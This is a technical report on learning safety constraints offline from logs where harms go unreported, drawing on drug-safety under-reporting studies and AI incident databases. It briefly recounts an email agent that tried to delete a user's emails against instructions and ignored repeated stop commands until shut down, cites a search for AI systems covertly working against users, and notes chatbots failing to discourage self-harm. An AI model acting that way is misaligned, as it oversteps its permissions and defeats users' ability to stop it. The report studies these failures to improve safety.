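# Learning safety constraints when harms are missing from the logs

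## How safety limits are learned from records, and what those records leave out

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a log of past behaviour, without trying anything out in the world. The log records situations, the actions that a person or a machine took in them, and what happened as a result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by acting, receiving a reward or a penalty, and adjusting. That is fine in a video game but dangerous in a car, which could crash while the program learns. Offline safe learning adds a limit on harm to the offline method, so the program must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average harm it causes under a fixed amount.

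Such a program learns about harm only from the log, where a harm that nobody recorded looks the same as a success. Researchers have mostly developed their methods on logs from simulators, where software marks every harm automatically. In logs of deployed AI systems, a harm is marked only if somebody notices and reports it.

### Reward, cost and budget

Take an assistant that manages someone's email. At each step it faces a situation s (the inbox and the user's instructions), takes an action a (reply, archive, delete) and ends up in a new situation s′. Beside each step the log stores a reward r, say 1 for every message the assistant handled properly, and a cost c, say 1 for every message the user needed and lost, and otherwise 0. A full run of steps, here one session, is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. With R for the total reward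 of a trajectory and C for its total cost, the problem is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy would produce, and d is the budget. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, state it in this form, except that they count later steps for slightly less than earlier ones. The technical name is a constrained Markov decision process.

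The budget limits an average, so with d = 0.01 a policy is within budget whether it loses one needed message in every hundred sessions or fifty in a single session out of five thousand. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that such a limit does not address violations in individual situations, and they use a stricter condition that must hold at every future step.

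The learner also cannot measure E[C] directly, because it never runs the policy, so it has to estimate it from the cost column of the log. A common technique combines the two goals by maximising R − λC, where λ is the weight on each unit of cost. In the version Gelo and colleagues use, λ rises while the average cost in a batch of data exceeds d and falls when it is below d. A harm stored as 0 adds nothing to that average, so it never raises λ.

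### What a learner does with the cost column

The standard benchmark is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released with *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks. The tasks are all simulated and involve either robots that must reach a goal without touching hazards or breaking a speed limit, or cars in traffic. The simulator's cost function records a value for every step in a column named "costs".

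One family of methods turns this column into a cost value function, which predicts how much cost will follow if the program takes action a in situation s. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit this function so that its prediction for each step matches the cost recorded there plus the discounted prediction for the next step. When the program estimates the reward from each action, it counts any action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget as worth zero. Liu and colleagues found that methods of this type are sometimes too cautious and sometimes reckless, even on fully labelled data. They attributed this to errors in the predicted cost, since an underestimate makes the safety penalty negligible.

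A cruder method discards every trajectory whose total cost exceeds the budget and trains the program to imitate the rest. It works surprisingly well. On the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks in DSRL, Liu and colleagues found that imitating the whole log produced about three times the permitted cost on average, while imitating only the safe trajectories produced about three quarters of it. Reward also fell, from 0.46 to 0.34 on their normalised scale. *Trajectory classification*, a variant, scores whole trajectories by return and total cost and imitates the better ones more heavily; *DexDICE* (2026) lists it among the methods that need an explicit cost on every step. Both methods sort trajectories by their recorded costs, so if an assistant destroyed a contract and nobody complained, they would treat that session as safe to imitate.

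Other methods train a classifier to separate safe from unsafe. Keswani and colleagues first convert the cost column into a violation score, which is −1 where the recorded cost is 0 and 25 where it is positive, so a situation whose harm went unrecorded is treated as meeting the constraint. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) start with all situations of zero cost and shrink the set round by round. A recorded step counts as a positive example if it shows no violation and leads to a situation still in the set. The resulting classifier approves or rejects actions once the system is in use. Because a situation wrongly removed from the safe set never comes back, their procedure keeps any situation that is followed by enough steps without a violation, even if the newly trained network would remove it. This protection is sensible in a simulator,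 but on a log with missing harms it would also keep unsafe situations in the set.

Some recent methods need much less labelling. Haroon and Fleming (2026) observe in *Certified Safety Curation* that benchmarks supply the cost function, while in practice writing it down is the hard part. Their method uses comparisons of which short clips look safer, plus 200 yes-or-no judgments of whether randomly drawn trajectories went over budget. The resulting policies stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen DSRL tasks, as many as policies trained to imitate the truly safe trajectories, but the method could certify the make-up of its training data on only four tasks. Gelo and colleagues' method needs only a signal at the first unsafe step of a run, such as a supervisor pressing stop, and spreads that signal back over the steps that led to it. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold on simulated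 driving and a simulated robot arm.

These gains are real, but the main experiments in both papers learn from a few correct labels, which is a different task from learning from a column in which many of the zeros are wrong. Haroon and Fleming take their judgments from the benchmark's own cost function so that labelling mistakes don't affect the comparison. Gelo and colleagues get their stop signals from an automatic evaluator.

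### Harm and recorded harm

Four symbols keep the event and the record apart. Let x stand for an interaction as the log describes it, meaning the situation and the action together. Then:

- y is whether the interaction really caused harm: 1 if it did, 0 if not.
- z is whether the log marks it as harmful. z = 0 means only that nobody recorded anything.
- e(x) is the reporting probability, the chance that a real harm in x ends up in the log.
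- q is the prevalence, the true share of harmful interactions.

Suppose the email assistant has run 10,000 sessions, 2% of them did harm, and users report one harm in four. Then 200 sessions did harm, but only 50 of them are marked. The other 150 are indistinguishable from the rest of the 9,950 unmarked sessions. A learner that treats z as y will estimate a harm rate of 0.5%. The marks alone cannot correct this estimate, because they are equally consistent with only 50 sessions doing harm and users reporting all of them.

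The notation requires marks to be reliable, so that z = 1 implies y = 1. This assumption needs checking where false complaints are common.

### Four gaps that look alike

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw connected to her inbox. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that the agent tried to delete her emails although she had told it to ask first. It kept going despite repeated commands to stop, and she had to shut it down at the computer it was running on. The entry is based on one news report, and the editors created it on 18 June, nearly four months after the event, so anyone who searched the database in April would not have found it.

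The two public accounts also disagree about what happened. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. If it did, y = 1, but if it only tried to, y is arguably 0 and the event was a near miss. The log of an email agent like this one can lack a harm mark for four different reasons.

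**The harm happened and nobody recorded it.** Suppose the agent deletes a contract, and the user either never misses it or asks for another copy without reporting the deletion. The harm occurred (y = 1) but the log records no harm (z = 0), so the log is factually wrong.

**Somebody stepped in.** The user sees the agent starting to delete and stops it in time, so y = 0 and z = 0. The log correctly records that no harm occurred, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would do unattended. This problem is well known in medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of septic shock. When doctors act on a warning and the patient's blood pressure holds, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

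Most interruptions of coding agents are plainly ordinary steering, so an intervention can't be assumed to be a harm that nearly happened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage. Definitions also differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, whereas the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential danger a "hazard".

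**The situation never came up.** Nobody has ever connected the agent to a shared office mailbox, so the log has no entry for it. Offline learning research has studied this gap the most. Xu and colleagues deal with it by raising the predicted cost of actions unlike those in the data until they count as unsafe. That doesn't help with unrecorded harm, because an unreported deletion is in the data with a cost of 0. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses logs with few or no unsafe examples by learning a model of how situations develop and identifying the ones that lead to trouble. Its tests include logs that contain only safe behaviour. A log full of unreported harm can look just like one of those, so whoever chooses the method has to know first which kind of log they have.

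**The label is wrong at random.** A tired reviewer might click the wrong box and pass a harmful session or flag a harmless one. Gelo and colleagues simulated this by flipping the safety labels of a random 20% of trajectories, and their method held up better than the alternatives. The same flip rate in the 10,000 email sessions would hide 40 of the 200 harms and mark 1,960 harmless sessions as harmful. Under-reporting in the earlier example hides 150 harms and adds no false ones. Robustness to random flips is therefore weak evidence of robustness to under-reporting, where every error labels a harmful session as safe.

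DSRL does include one test with errors in a single direction. Liu and colleagues relabelled up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost, and some methods deteriorated drastically. This corresponds to a reporting probability of 90% or more, a much milder condition than a reporting probability of one in four. They also raised the rewards of the same trajectories, to mimic reckless behaviour that happened to turn out well, so the deterioration cannot be attributed to the missing costs alone.

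The rest of this report is mainly about harm that happened but was not recorded. The other gaps come up again where they affect a remedy for under-reporting, as they do whenever a real log has several gaps at once.

### An unmarked record is unlabeled

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains a classifier from some examples known to belong to one class and others that could belong to either. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient is free of. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may have undiagnosed diabetes. They call treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy the "most naive" assumption, and add that people often make it anyway because it lets them use standard tools. Reading z = 0 as "safe" makes the same assumption.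 *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) applies PU learning to under-reporting by treating reported cases as positive and unreported ones as unlabeled. This suits harm logs, where a recorded harm is fairly trustworthy but a blank is ambiguous. Sorting the blanks requires an assumption about which harms get reported or how harmful and harmless cases differ, and if that assumption is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. PU learning also developed around classifying separate cases, such as patients, web pages or advertisements, whereas a policy chooses its own actions and may most often choose those whose harms people fail to report.

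## Where harms are lost between the event and the record

Suppose the email assistant deletes a signed contract. Five things have to happen before the deletion appears in the log as z = 1.

1. Someone notices. The user goes looking for the contract and finds that it is gone.
2. They attribute the loss to the assistant, and not to their own slip or a colleague's tidying.
3. They judge it worth reporting. A user who gets a fresh copy in ten minutes may not bother.
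4. They report it, which means finding the form and filling it in.
5. The operator accepts the report and keeps it. A support worker may close the ticket as user error, or the company may delete old tickets before anyone builds a training set from them.

Write p₁(x) for the chance that someone notices a harm in x, p₂(x) for the chance that they attribute it correctly once they have noticed it, and so on down the list. The reporting probability is then

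e(x) = p₁(x) · p₂(x) · p₃(x) · p₄(x) · p₅(x)

Each factor is conditional on the harm having passed the earlier stages, so the formula holds even if the stages influence one another. If each of five stages passes 60% of the harms that reach it, about 8% of harms end up in the log (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Of the 200 harmful sessions among the assistant's 10,000, about 16 would be marked. Perfecting one stage, for example with a form so easy that everyone who means to report does so, would raise the total to only 13%.

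An average pass rate can hide which harms go missing. Suppose half of all harms are obvious and pass each of the five stages with probability 90%, while the other half are subtle and pass each with probability 30%. The average at every stage is still 60%, but the log now records 59% of the obvious harms and 0.2% of the subtle ones. It holds 30% of all harms, which looks much better than the 8% it would hold if every harm passed each stage with probability 60%, yet more than 99% of the recorded harms are obvious. A program trained on that log would have almost no examples of subtle harm to learn from.

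*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public AI incident databases. It has six filters because it separates creating a record from disclosing it and adds a check on whether the event fits the database's definitions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue that biases at different filters multiply, but they don't put a number on any filter, so the numbers have to come from medicine.

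### The best-measured case

Once a drug is on sale, regulators monitor it mainly through spontaneous reporting, waiting for doctors, patients and firms to send in suspected reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of reactions go unreported. The median was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82–98%, so e is about 0.06 in the notation used here.

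To get a percentage like that, somebody has to count the reactions nobody reported. The studies did this by searching much harder than usual in a limited setting, then checking how many of the reactions they found had also reached the official system. Millar (2001), a family doctor in Dingwall, Scotland, ran a search of this kind. Doctors logged 272 suspected reactions in 16,253 appointments over six months, and in that time they completed one yellow card, the British reporting form. Spot checks at times the doctors did not know about showed that they were still missing 27% of reactions. If that held for the whole six months, the true number was nearer 370. An intensive count is therefore a floor, and a reporting rate calculated from it is probably too high. (Statistical methods can estimate the missing number without such a search, at the price of further assumptions.)

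Hazell and Shakir found that even serious drug reactions mostly go unreported. In five general-practice studies, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was 95%. In 19 studies that each tracked a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

These totals do not show where in the chain the reactions disappear, but other studies cover parts of it. In *Recognition of adverse drug events in older hospitalized medical patients*, an expert team reviewed the charts of 250 patients in three Dutch hospitals and found that the medical teams had missed about 20% of the drug-related harms. The medical teams missed more of the mild and moderate harms (23.2%) than of the severe ones (16.5%), and tended to miss harms that produced no new symptom or were only possibly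 caused by a drug. So they noticed about 80% of the harms and attributed them to drugs.

In *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs* (1998), Martin, Kapoor and colleagues measured the next step, how often doctors report the reactions they suspect. They sent questionnaires to family doctors in England about ten new drugs. The doctors listed 3,045 events that they suspected were reactions, and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%, to the regulator. Doctors were supposed to report every suspected reaction to a new drug, however minor. Multiplying 80% by 9% gives 7%, close to the 6% that Hazell and Shakir's median implies. The match is partly luck, since elderly Dutch inpatients and the patients of English family doctors are in very different settings, but it suggests that most of the loss comes after a doctor suspects the drug.

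Doctors do not always recognize when a drug has caused harm. *Drug-related emergency department visits* found that doctors in one emergency department mentioned the drug link in their discharge notes for only 11.4% of the visits that a specialist team classed as drug-related. In some of the other visits, the doctor may have suspected a drug but not written it down.

Harms can also be lost when reports are filed but incomplete. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Brazilian study in which only 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to assess whether the drug had caused the reaction. By contrast, 75.6% of more than 8,000 Japanese reports were rated well documented, though the studies used different standards.

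### One group of harms followed from end to end

In a rare case, investigators followed the same harms in American hospitals through several stages. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) found 299 harms in the records of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and asked the hospitals what they had done about each one. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) (CMS is the agency that runs Medicare), hospitals answered for 266 of the harms. They had captured 94 of those (35%) in an incident or surveillance system, and had reported 12 of the 94 (13%) to anyone outside. Those 12 were 4.5% of the 266 harms.

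The 4.5% needs some care because it was unclear whether the hospital had captured another 16% of the harms. The count of outside reports also leaves out confidential reports to patient safety organisations, and reporting was not mandatory for most of the 94. Still, federal or state rules required reports on 15 of them, and hospitals reported five of those. State rules covered eight of the 15, and hospitals did not report seven of these, including two that contributed to deaths.

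Many harms in hospitals went unrecorded because of judgments about what to report. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and for another 18%, recording that kind of event was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* traces this to narrow definitions of harm, so a better reporting form would not have captured these events.

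### Why people do not report

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and grouped the reasons for underreporting using the "seven deadly sins" that drug-safety researcher William Inman proposed in 1976. Ignorance, which includes the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which covers lack of time, forgetting and procrastination, appeared in 85%. Complacency, the belief that a drug on the market must be safe, appeared in 46%, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 45%. About a third of the studies mentioned doubt that anyone could tell whether the drug had caused the reaction.

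Those percentages are the share of studies that mentioned each reason, not the share of doctors. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents said it affected their reporting. The reasons also act at different stages. Doubt about the cause stops a report at attribution, complacency stops it at judgment, and lethargy and missing forms stop it after the doctor has decided to report.

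Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 studies, ten of which mentioned ignorance. Patients also said that the reaction had passed, that they had stopped taking the drug, or that reporting was the doctor's job.

Both reviews rest mainly on surveys, which are a poor way to learn why people don't return forms, because those people are unlikely to return the survey either. The largest patient study had a response rate of 6%, and no study in either review described the people who didn't respond. The reasons listed are probably right, since they recur across dozens of countries, but their ranking is less reliable.

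### Which harms get through

If every harm had the same chance of reaching the log, one multiplier would repair the count. The medical evidence is against this, and familiarity is the clearest reason. Martin and colleagues sorted the suspected reactions by whether they were serious and whether the official product information already listed them:

| Kind of reaction | Suspected | Reported | Share reported |
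|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not listed | 81 | 26 | 32.1% |
| Serious, listed | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Not serious, listed | 1,443 | 94 | 6.5% |

Serious reactions were three times as likely to be reported if they were new (unlisted). Known reactions were only slightly more likely to be reported if they were serious, though this figure is rough because that group had only seven reports. Across these three groups, serious unlisted reactions made up 5% of the events and 20% of the reports. Doctors' explanations are consistent with this. In a survey that Aung and colleagues cite, 76% of physicians said one reason for not reporting a reaction was that it was already well known. Cancer treatment is an extreme case because side effects are routine. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* found that almost half of those who had ever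 reported an event did not believe they reported all the serious ones.

Leaving out expected harms makes sense for a regulator looking for surprises, but it is a very poor way to filter data for a program learning how often each action does harm, because the program needs those harms in its data too.

In general practice, more severe harms were more likely to be recorded, but the hospitals in the HHS OIG study were no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones. In Canada, doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, even though this reaction is life-threatening and causes large areas of skin to detach.

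Reporting also depends on who is harmed. In the three patient studies that found an effect of education, better-educated people were more likely to report. Single studies found the same for city dwellers and people with higher incomes, while findings on age are mixed. *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations* (Schulson, Novack and Folcarelli, 2021) compared harms detected by automated systems with those staff reported voluntarily at one site, and found that voluntary reports may undercount harm to some racial and ethnic groups. A learner that used only the voluntary reports could underestimate the risk to those patients.

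The log may contain neither the severity of the outcome nor the education of the person harmed. Two interactions that look identical in the log can then have very different chances of being reported, and e(x) is only the average of those chances. A correction based on logged features cannot remove this difference.

### The same losses in AI

For AI, the gaps are easy to describe and mostly lack denominators.

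The AI Incident Database relies on press coverage. No general law required reports of AI failures when it began, so, as its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains, its editors built it from events notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. They ask readers to treat the contents as "public incidents" and not as everything known to have happened. Volunteers submit the articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named people had made 4,932, mostly after happening to read about an incident. Developers and deployers add little. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a response on file since the editors began collecting responses from these firms.

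Claims about how this skews the record rest mostly on argument rather than measurement. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches incidents to US company filings, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, suggests that journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine, which would resemble the doctors' familiarity effect. It also points out that rising public attention pushes the count up. Nobody can tell from the count alone which effect is larger. The few areas with mandatory reporting allow a direct test.

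Harms that build up slowly may never produce a distinct event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and argues that growing dependence on a chatbot, or subtle persuasion by one, rarely produces anything a newspaper could report. Every account in the collection came from a third party, such as a journalist or a litigant, and none came from a child. Any estimate of how many harms the collection misses is a guess.

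Mengesha and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm when US users sought support for it. They extended OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot and arrived at about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024. The AI Incident Database held two matching cases for that year, both suicides. If the harm to be learned is the bad reply itself, press records therefore miss nearly all of it. The two figures don't give the probability that an injury is reported, since most of those conversations presumably did not end in one. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

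Some people do not know that anything went wrong. Doctors missed a fifth of drug harms in patients they were examining, and a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening model usually has much less information than those doctors had. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a search of posts on X for AI systems covertly working against their users' intentions, argues that less technical users may not recognise such behaviour, and that confidentiality stops many professionals from sharing transcripts. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the rate found in the posts, but measuring the difference would require the developers' internal monitoring data.

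Firms have their own reason not to record the harms their AI has done, because those records can be used against them in court. A plaintiff must establish a harm to win damages, and a court may order a company to hand over its documents. Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, makes this point in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026). He cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the result. The firms that best understand a failure therefore have the most to lose by describing it. Laws in the EU and California require some reports, but only for the most serious or safety-critical cases.

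This argument rests on incentives, and McGregor gives no count of harms that were never written down. Drug safety research lends it moderate support. Fear of lawsuits appeared in 19 of the 65 studies García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, where an average of about 20% of respondents cited it, far less often than ignorance or lethargy. Those respondents were individual professionals, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risk differently. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. A September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of residents' falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay. The study did not measure motive, and when HHS OIG asked hospitals about their missing reports, the answers mostly pointed to confusion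 about the rules.

McGregor advises companies to keep collecting the information and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements in a way that does not add to their liability. Many firms already hold what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, and conversation logs often include ratings and monitor flags. This approach could work well for engineers, who learn what to fix, but it works less well for a program that learns from the log. If a user reports the deleted contract and the company files the report as a bug in the archive function, the first four stages have all succeeded, but z is still 0.

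## What missing harms do to a learned constraint

If people reported the same fraction of each kind of harm, a log would understate all risks by the same factor, and a program trained on it would allow more harm than its designers' limit. Because reporting is uneven, the log can also rank the risks wrongly, and then the program shifts towards the more harmful action. Both results follow from short calculations. There are far fewer experiments, and hardly any of them omit harms from the data the way unfiled complaints do.

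### A looser budget than the one on paper

Suppose that a share h(x) of the interactions of type x do harm, that people record a share e(x) of those harms, and that nobody records a harm that did not happen. The log then shows harm at the rate

recorded rate = e(x) · h(x)

The same factor applies to cost, provided that people report large and small harms of type x equally often. A policy's expected cost is a sum over the interactions it brings about. If e is the same for all of them, it comes out of the sum:

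recorded cost = e · true cost

A learner that keeps recorded harm within d therefore permits true harm of up to d/e. If the email assistant may lose one needed message per hundred sessions, and users report one loss in four, the actual limit is four per hundred. At the 6% reporting rate typical of drug reactions, it would be about seventeen.

When reporting varies, let e_min be the smallest reporting probability. The recorded cost is then at least e_min times the true cost, so a policy that keeps the recorded cost within the budget d can have a true cost as high as d/e_min. This can happen if all the harm it does is of the worst-reported kind. If people never report some kind of harm, e_min is zero and the budget does not limit that harm. How far the true cost can exceed the budget depends on the reporting rate for the harms the new policy would cause, which may be far from the average rate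 in the old log.

Methods that discard the bad runs and imitate the rest have the same problem. Of the 10,000 email sessions, 200 did harm, but only 50 of those are marked as harmful. Discarding the 50 leaves 150 harmful sessions among 9,950, so the harm rate in the training data falls only from 2% to 1.5%. Runs with many violations can also pass the filter. If the limit is 20 violations per run and each violation is recorded independently with probability one in four, the log of a run with 60 violations would show about 15, and the run would pass roughly 95% of the time.

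Unsafe runs left in the data do more damage the more strongly the learner optimizes for reward. Haroon and Fleming trained several learners on data that their filter had certified as at most 40% unsafe. Plain imitation stayed within budget in 22 of 24 cases because most of the runs it copied were safe. For every navigation task, the Constrained Decision Transformer, which chooses actions to match a requested return, exceeded the budget with at least one of the training sets. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, they kept only the higher-reward half of a training set that still held many unsafe runs. The mean cost rose to 82, against a budget of 20. Unsafe runs in these data tend to earn more reward, so selecting for reward favors them.

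### A classifier that never reaches its threshold

A classifier trained on the marks learns the chance of a mark. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the score equals the true probability of the label, as Low, Gong and Kumar note in *TraCeS* (2026), which presents a method for learning safety limits from verdicts on whole runs. With enough data, the score for x is therefore e(x) · h(x), which is at most e(x) because h(x) is at most 1. If users report one harm in four, an action that always does harm scores 0.25, so the classifier flags nothing at the common threshold of 0.5.

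When the reporting rate is constant, the scores are too low but still in the right order, so halving e gives a threshold that works (0.125 in this case). Uneven reporting disturbs the order. For example, suppose one action always does a subtle harm, which users report 5% of the time, and another does an obvious harm in one use out of five, which they report half the time. The scores are 0.05 and 0.10, so any threshold low enough to flag the first action also flags the second, which usually does no harm.

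When events are rare, engineers often give the positive examples extra weight in training. Counting each one 19 times lowers the effective threshold from 50% to 5%, which may be enough to make the classifier flag something, but it doesn't change how the classifier ranks cases.

### Two ways to clear an inbox

Suppose the email assistant can delete old messages by two methods. Method A shows the user a list of what it deleted, so users report half of its mistakes. Method B is faster and earns more reward, but it shows no list, so users report only 5% of its mistakes. The log holds 50,000 uses of each method, and the designers will accept harm in up to 2.5% of uses.

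| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 1,000 (2%) | 2,000 (4%) |
| Share that users report | 50% | 5% |
| Recorded harms | 500 (1%) | 100 (0.2%) |
| Recorded rate multiplied by five | 5% | 1% |

Only A is within budget. (The budget limits the average harm rate, so a policy that mixed the two methods could use B up to a quarter of the time.) But in the log both methods are well below 2.5%, so the learner picks B, which has the higher reward but causes harm in 4% of uses. The size of the log makes the error harder to spot. With 50,000 uses, the 95% margin of error on B's recorded rate is about 0.04 percentage points, so that rate looks precise even though the true rate is twenty times higher.

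Scaling up the recorded harm rates to account for unreported harms can make matters worse, even when the overall reporting rate is accurate. Here 600 of the 3,000 harms have a mark, which is 20%, so the designers multiply every rate by five. This gives rates of 5% for A and 1% for B, which over 50,000 uses of each method make the correct total of 3,000 harms. But the division between the methods is badly wrong. A appears to do harm at twice the permitted rate and B at less than half of it, so the learner still picks B and now also forbids A.

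If users reported 20% of the mistakes of both methods, the recorded rates would be 0.4% and 0.8%, and multiplying by five would recover the true rates and the right choice. But the more harmful method looks safer whenever the reporting rates differ by a larger factor than the harm rates. Here, users are ten times as likely to report a mistake by A as one by B, while B does only twice as much harm. Reporting gaps of that order are plausible, since English family doctors reported serious, unlisted drug reactions about five times as often as mild, listed ones.

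In the example, A has the worse record *because* it shows people what it did, so training on this log discourages the assistant from keeping its users informed.

### How the error reaches earlier steps

Missing marks also distort the cost value function, which many offline methods use to predict later harm:

Q_c(s, a) = c + γ · E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, often 0.99. The prediction expands to the sum of all later costs, each multiplied by a power of γ. Later unreported harms are missing from that sum, so the prediction is too low by their discounted total.

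Suppose the assistant chooses between A and B at the start of a session and deletes messages ten steps later. The choice itself harms nobody, so its recorded cost of 0 is correct, and an engineer who checked the first-step labels would find nothing wrong. The true values at that step are 1.8% for A and 3.6% for B (0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90), but the function trained on the log predicts 0.9% for A and 0.18% for B. The method of Xu and colleagues ignores reward from actions whose predicted cost is over the limit, but it would count the reward from B in full.

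Neural networks also spread costs to similar situations, which is often useful. On five simulated running tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that a learned score that spread rare costs to neighbouring situations gave safe policies, while at least one score built from exact costs did not. A network fitted to a log with missing marks will spread the false zeros in the same way, so hundreds of blanks can outweigh a handful of marks.

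Gelo and colleagues spread a stop signal back over the steps of a run, but this cannot restore a signal that is missing. They prove that the costs their method assigns to the steps add up to the cost recorded for the whole run, so the spreading leaves the constraint unchanged. If nobody recorded the harm in a run, that total is zero. The network may well assign some cost to the risky early steps, because they resemble steps in runs that somebody stopped, but a balancing term at the last step subtracts it.

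### Why caution about rare actions does not help

Offline methods have a built-in caution called pessimism, which penalizes actions that seldom appear in the log because estimates for them are unreliable. But the most common actions can also cause unreported harm, and pessimism does little to discourage them. For example, the penalty that Xu and colleagues put on unfamiliar actions leaves familiar ones unchanged. In some methods the penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is about thirty times smaller for an action with 50,000 uses than for one with 50, and B gets almost no penalty.

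Pessimism can produce safe behaviour even from wrong reward labels, if the data has a helpful bias. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hopping robot on logs in which they had replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true values. The resulting policies often kept the robot upright longer than policies that imitated the data. The researchers' explanation is that pessimism steers a policy towards situations that the log covers, and the log covered mostly safe ones. In their grid-world example, recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, so a policy had to avoid the lava to stay within the recorded data, regardless of the reward labels.

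They prove that offline learning of this kind is safe regardless of the reward labels if the data are safe. A log full of unreported harm doesn't meet that condition. The helpful bias is likely to be missing too. A user who notices the assistant deleting a contract may shut it down and cut the session short, as the lava did. If the user notices nothing, the session ends normally and looks like any other. Pessimism may therefore give some protection against harms that people interrupt but don't report, but it gives little against harms they never notice.

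Some of the logs in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* lack the harmful interactions altogether. A learner that stays close to such data also stays close to safe behaviour. But deleting only the marks leaves the harmful behaviour in the data for the learner to copy.

### Zero is cautious for reward and reckless for cost

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied logs in which many steps had no reward label. They gave those steps a reward of zero, the lowest possible, and found that this often worked better than training a model to guess the missing rewards. One reason it can work is that zero is a pessimistic guess about reward, so if it is wrong, the program undervalues a good action. For cost, zero is the most optimistic guess, so an unreported deletion is treated as perfectly safe.

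A second difference concerns scale. Yu and colleagues show that zero-filling adds no extra loss when labelled and unlabelled steps have the same distribution, because all rewards then shrink by the same factor and the best policy doesn't change. But a budget is a fixed number, so when all costs shrink by the same factor, more policies fit under it, including some whose true costs exceed it.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the error. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the average error from zero-filling equals the unlabelled share of the data times the average size of the rewards there, so a longer log has the same error if both stay the same. For the email assistant, the corresponding figure is the rate of unrecorded harm, which is 2% × 75% = 1.5% of sessions whether the log has ten thousand sessions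 or ten million. Unlike the readers of a harm log, researchers who fill in rewards also know which labels are missing.

Filling the blanks with the highest cost also fails. *DexDICE* considers a rule that labels every step outside a set of safe demonstrations as unsafe, even though many of those steps are safe. A cost function trained on these labels overestimates the unsafe region. The program may then avoid too many safe actions to be useful, or its safety check may become so unreliable that it lets unsafe actions through.

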